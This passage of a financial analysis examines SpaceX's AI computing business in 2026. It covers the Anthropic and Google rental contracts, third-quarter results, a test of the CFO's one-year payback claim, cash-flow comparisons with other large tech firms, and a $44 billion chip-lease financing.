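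SpaceX values these deals more cautiously in its accounts than the headlines did. In August it reported $14.1 billion of "contracted sales" from its new computing agreements, which it defines as the value of the period in which neither party can cancel. Six months of Anthropic's original fee and six months of Google's come to $13.0 billion, so the reported figure is roughly consistent with SpaceX counting only the initial periods and the notice periods. The Anthropic and Google contracts had a maximum value of about $75 billion at the time.

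SpaceX said in August that it had signed another $6.7 billion of computing contracts since June. In November, Musk said Anthropic had told him it would most likely want 10 gigawatts more. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026) stresses that this was not an order or a contract, and that Anthropic had announced no such plan. SpaceX had 1.7 gigawatts in total at the end of September.

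### July to September

In the third quarter SpaceX made its first operating profit as a public company, $2.79 billion, according to Gerut (2026) in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. Revenue nearly doubled from the previous quarter to $14.575 billion. AI brought in $7.560 billion of that, overtaking Connectivity at $5.248 billion.

Connectivity had an operating profit of $2.367 billion. The AI segment had an operating profit of $431 million, compared with a loss of $1.7 billion a year earlier, according to ABC Color's *SpaceX perdió 1.084 millones de dólares en los nueve primeros meses* (2026). These two segments account for all of the company's operating profit, so the Space segment must have roughly broken even. Net income was higher, at $4.4 billion, but at least $1.6 billion of it came from outside the company's operations, so operating profit is a better measure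 of how the business did.

AI's improvement looks larger in adjusted EBITDA. Teslarati's *SpaceX delivers blockbuster Q3 results as Super Intelligence segment booms* (2026) reports $5.0 billion for the segment and $8.8 billion for the whole company. That leaves $3.8 billion for Space and Connectivity, which spent $3.1 billion on their own equipment. They had perhaps $0.7 billion left over, after two quarters of small deficits.

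SpaceX's capital spending was $19,593 million, of which $16,444 million, or 84%, went to AI. The AI segment still spent over $11 billion more than it earned. Unlike in 2025, its own customers paid for almost a third of its capital spending. Spare cash from the other two segments could have paid for about 4%.

Free cash flow was minus $10.0 billion, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* (2026). Operations must then have brought in about $9.6 billion, four times as much as in the second quarter. Cash and securities fell by almost exactly the same amount as the shortfall, from $100 billion to about $90 billion, so SpaceX was covering it with the money it had raised in June.

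Much of the improvement came from one customer. SpaceX's filing attributes 34.5% of the quarter's revenue, or about $5.0 billion, to an unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. That customer's share was 19.5% in the second quarter. The $5.0 billion is two thirds of the AI segment's revenue and about equal to its adjusted EBITDA, so if Anthropic had paid nothing and costs had stayed the same, the segment would have earned roughly nothing toward its capital spending. SpaceX could presumably have rented the machines to someone else, but that option depends on computing capacity staying scarce.

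SpaceX spent $40.0 billion on AI equipment in the first nine months of 2026, more than three times the 2025 total, and AI made up 83% of its capital spending. SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, expected total capital spending of between $35 billion and $40 billion from October to December, according to Fakti's *SpaceX beats expectations with $14.6 billion in revenue* (2026). Hargreaves Lansdown give the same range, but KSL reported that spending would stay near the third quarter's level. The higher figure fits better with SpaceX's plan to have between 2.5 and 3 gigawatts by the end of the year. It would bring capital spending for 2026 to between $83 billion and $88 billion, about four times the 2025 figure.

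### The one-year payback claim

On SpaceX's first earnings call, in August, Johnsen said that "current economics" gave a "less than one-year payback on our new capital deployments for compute", Global News reported. Payback is the time an investment takes to bring in as much cash as it cost, which for data centers is usually years. Space Daily called Johnsen's figure a management claim based on early contracts, which the filed accounts do not prove.

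The Google contract covers about 110,000 processors. If they are like those in the newest Colossus II cluster, they draw about 2.0 kilowatts each, or 220 megawatts in all.

SpaceX does not publish what a cluster of that size costs. But it spent $40.0 billion on AI from January to September 2026, while its nameplate capacity rose by 0.9 gigawatts, which works out to about $44 million per megawatt. Hargreaves Lansdown uses a range of $30 million to $50 million per megawatt. At $44 million, the 220 megawatts Google rents would cost about $9.8 billion. Google pays $920 million a month, so on this basis SpaceX would get its money back in about 11 months, and Johnsen was right.

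That calculation leaves out the cost of running the machines. Between the second and third quarters, the AI segment's revenue rose by $5.0 billion and its adjusted EBITDA by about $3.9 billion, so each extra dollar of revenue came with about 23 cents of extra costs. Some of those costs belonged to Cursor, which SpaceX bought during the quarter, but 23% of revenue is a reasonable guess for the running costs. Subtracting them reduces the monthly income from Google's machines to about $710 million and lengthens the payback to 14 months. With running costs included, the claim holds only if the equipment costs less than about $39 million per megawatt.

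It may well cost less, because some of the $40.0 billion paid for machines delivered in 2025 and some for sites that SpaceX had not yet finished. But the figure omits equipment that SpaceX leased or had not yet paid for. A computer could plausibly pay for itself in about a year if SpaceX rents it out at 2026 prices from the day it is installed and the customer stays.

Changing those conditions makes a large difference:

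| Google's 110,000 processors | Months to pay back |
|---|---:|
| Rent only | 11 |
| Rent minus running costs | 14 |
| The same, but the machines stand idle for three months | 17 |
| Google leaves after six months, and after three idle months a new customer pays half as much | 31 |
| Google leaves after six months, and nobody replaces it | never |

The table assumes that idle machines cost nothing to run, which slightly understates costs. In the last case, SpaceX would have recovered about $4.2 billion of its $9.8 billion. The contract binds Google for six months, including the notice period.

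Google owes its monthly fee whether or not it uses the processors. Idle machines therefore matter less in a contract like this than in ordinary cloud computing, where customers pay by the hour. SpaceX bears the cost of idle machines mainly before a contract starts and after it ends.

The payback period depends just as much on the rent. Google pays about $4.2 million a month for each megawatt. Anthropic's original contract works out to about $2.5 million, probably because many of the processors it covered were older. If new equipment earned only that much, it would take 18 months to recover its cost, not counting running costs.

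An investment with a long payback can still be a good one, because after 31 months the servers would have about half of their five- or six-year lives left. The danger is that newer chips will push rents so low in those later years that they barely cover the old servers' electricity.

Some outsiders have claimed a much faster payback than Johnsen did. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* compared Anthropic's $1.25 billion a month with the deleted cost figure of $2.7 million per megawatt, and concluded that SpaceX could recover its capital spending "in under a month", or in 2.2 months if the cost were twice as high. The results are slightly inconsistent, since half of 2.2 months is just over a month.

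The larger problem is that the $2.7 million, like PitchBook's estimate, evidently leaves out the processors. SpaceX spent about 16 times as much per megawatt in 2026. Johnsen also had every reason to present the investment favorably, so if SpaceX really earned its money back in a month, he would hardly have said only "less than one-year".

A rough estimate from the third-quarter results also suggests a payback period of a little over a year. SpaceX spent $23.6 billion on AI in the first half of 2026, and the AI segment's adjusted EBITDA was about $5.6 billion higher in the third quarter than in the first, equivalent to about $22 billion a year. This estimate overstates the return on the new equipment, because part of the increase came from renting out machines that xAI had bought in 2024 and 2025.

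### How other large companies pay

Tunguz put numbers on the contrast that Reuters had drawn in April between SpaceX and cash-rich companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft. He divided each company's operating cash flow by its capital spending. A result above 100% means that a company could pay for its equipment without outside money. His figures for the other four companies, with SpaceX's from its own accounts, are these, in billions of dollars:

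| April to June 2026 | Operating cash flow | Capital spending | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Microsoft | 55.4 | 35.8 | 155% |
| Meta | 31.9 | 30.1 | 106% |
| Alphabet | 39.1 | 44.9 | 87% |
| Amazon | 45.4 | 54.2 | 84% |
| SpaceX | 2.4 | 18.4 | 13% |

Tunguz gives SpaceX 12% because he used the whole first half of the year. Microsoft's 155% excludes equipment it acquired through finance leases. Including that equipment raises Microsoft's capital spending to $41.0 billion and lowers its ratio to 135%, still well above the other four companies.

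SpaceX spent the least of the five companies but had the largest shortfall, at $16.0 billion, compared with $8.8 billion at Amazon and $5.8 billion at Alphabet. Amazon and Alphabet also needed outside money or savings that quarter, so they no longer fit Reuters' contrast as well as Microsoft does.

SpaceX's ratio of operating cash flow to capital spending was 33% in 2025, counting xAI and X. It fell to 10% in the first quarter of 2026, then rose to 13% in the second and about 49% in the third, mostly because of Anthropic. Capital spending of $35 billion or more in the fourth quarter would probably lower the ratio again, unless operating cash flow grew just as fast.

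### What investors objected to

SpaceX's shares closed as high as $211 in June but had fallen to $125.33 by 4 August, just before the company published its first results. The next day they closed at $108.27, down 13.6% and a fifth below the price in the share sale, even though revenue had beaten expectations. Melissa Otto of Visible Alpha told Fortune (2026) that the shares fell because AI capital spending was more than twice what analysts had expected. In Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO*, she described a wider worry that AI infrastructure would not earn enough to justify the cash it needed.

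By 5 August, all the bonds SpaceX had sold in June were also trading below face value, according to Tunguz. Those due in 2031 had lost about 2%, and those due in 2056 about 10%. Long-term bonds react more to changes in interest rates, but the larger loss on the 2056 bonds also fits the doubts investors had shown about SpaceX's distant future when they bought them.

Drew Cupps, a portfolio manager at Polen Capital, which owns SpaceX shares, told Global News that the relationship between capital spending and revenue was "unsustainable". He said that either spending had to fall or revenue had to grow tremendously, and that which one an investor expected depended on their faith in Musk. Michael Monaghan, who manages a fund that also holds the shares, sided with management. He thought new computers earned back their cost so fast that they were more like inventory than a long-term investment.

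Monaghan's comparison works while customers keep renting. A shop that can't sell its stock loses the price of one delivery and can order less next time. SpaceX has to order processors and build sites months ahead, and it needs customers to rent the machines for years.

Johnsen answered in August that demand exceeded supply and that the company was on course for annualized revenue of $100 billion by the end of the year. The third-quarter results gave his claim considerable support. Revenue was already running at $58 billion a year, and SpaceX expected between $33 billion and $37 billion in the first quarter of 2027 alone. Cupps had said that revenue would have to grow tremendously, and it did in that one quarter. The shares rose in after-hours trading on 20 October, to around $154 according to ABC Color.

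In an interview with Ben Thompson published two days after the results, Craig Moffett of the research firm MoffettNathanson argued that the AI boom ultimately needs businesses outside the technology industry to pay for AI. One good quarter cannot show whether they will. EconoTimes notes that SpaceX's filing does not list its computing customers' industries. The three known customers, Anthropic, Google and Reflection AI, all develop AI models.

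SpaceX's rents therefore depend on how much those companies can earn from customers or raise from investors. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its share sale in November, enough to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month for a little over two years. It had also committed to spend about $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Some of SpaceX's revenue may thus come from Anthropic's shareholders, much as xAI's shareholders paid for its computers in 2025. Musk's remark that Anthropic wants another 10 gigawatts does not resolve Moffett's concern, because the extra demand would come from the same customer. Anthropic is also starting to lease chips directly and place them in data centers operated on its behalf, which could eventually reduce its need for SpaceX.

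SpaceX assumes in its longer-term forecasts that computing capacity will stay scarce. According to 凤凰网, it expects between $300 billion and $500 billion of revenue from AI computing once it has 10 gigawatts in service. Ten gigawatts would bring in about $290 billion a year at the rent in Anthropic's original contract, and about $500 billion at Google's rent. SpaceX therefore seems to have applied 2026 rents to a much larger number of machines. Rents may well fall if SpaceX and its competitors all add capacity on that scale.

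Analysts still expected spending to keep rising. In the forecasts that Otto collected before the October results, SpaceX's capital spending rises from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028. Gerut also cites a forecast that debt will rise from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029. The starting figure seems to be SpaceX's total liabilities at the end of 2025, which include customers' advance payments and suppliers' bills. Its debt at that point, including finance leases, was $22.9 billion, so if the $350 billion is all debt, debt would grow to about 15 times that amount.

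Starlink will also need much more money. The same forecasts show Connectivity's capital spending rising from $4.2 billion in 2025 to $22.8 billion in 2028. In October SpaceX agreed to buy more radio spectrum for Starlink's mobile service, reportedly for $8 billion, which is more than six times what Connectivity had left over in the second quarter.

### Borrowing for the next generation of chips

After the October results, Hargreaves Lansdown expected SpaceX to need more cash within six months, though on an optimistic view the company could fund itself by 2028. In November, the investment firm Apollo and the bank Goldman Sachs arranged about $44 billion of SpaceX financing for Nvidia's next generation of processors, Vera Rubin. ABC Money's *Apollo, Goldman price $44bn SpaceX financing for GPU buildout* (2026) reports that investors wanted more than was on offer, and that the machines should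 start arriving in the first half of 2027. By the third week of November, SpaceX's shares had fallen back below their June price, to $129.54.

Saturn Funding Trust sells notes to investors and passes the money to another company, which buys these chips and leases them to SpaceX (UA.News, *SpaceX raises $44B for Nvidia chips through SPV*, 2026). SpaceX's rent repays the investors. The rating agency KBRA does not expect the debt to appear on SpaceX's balance sheet, although SpaceX will have to record what it owes under the leases once they begin.

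The arrangement will make SpaceX's capital spending a worse guide to its investment in AI, because leased processors do not count as capital spending. The $44 billion is more than SpaceX spent on AI equipment in the first nine months of 2026, so AI's share of capital spending could fall in 2027 even as the company installs more AI hardware than ever.

The borrowing was fairly expensive. The largest group of notes yields 8.259%, according to El Balad's *أيلون ماسك يقترض 40 مليار دولار لشراء رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي*, compared with an average of 5.95% for highly rated American bonds. Davis Hebert of the research firm CreditSights said that losses on SpaceX's June bonds had made investors warier. Investors were also still working out how long AI processors stay useful and what they are worth second-hand.

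SpaceX nevertheless borrows much more cheaply than companies that mainly rent out AI computing. Bonds due in 2031 from CoreWeave, one of the best-known such companies, yielded 16.57% on 1 December. SpaceX's large cash reserves and Starlink's steady income probably each explain part of the difference. Starlink still seems to contribute to AI mainly by giving lenders confidence, as it did with the bridge loan in March.

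The leases last about five years, and SpaceX has to keep paying even if the equipment breaks down or a natural disaster destroys it. If the whole $44 billion carried the 8.259% rate and SpaceX repaid it in equal installments, it would pay about $11 billion a year, nearly as much as Connectivity's 2025 revenue. Once their initial periods end, Anthropic and Google can stop paying SpaceX after 90 days.
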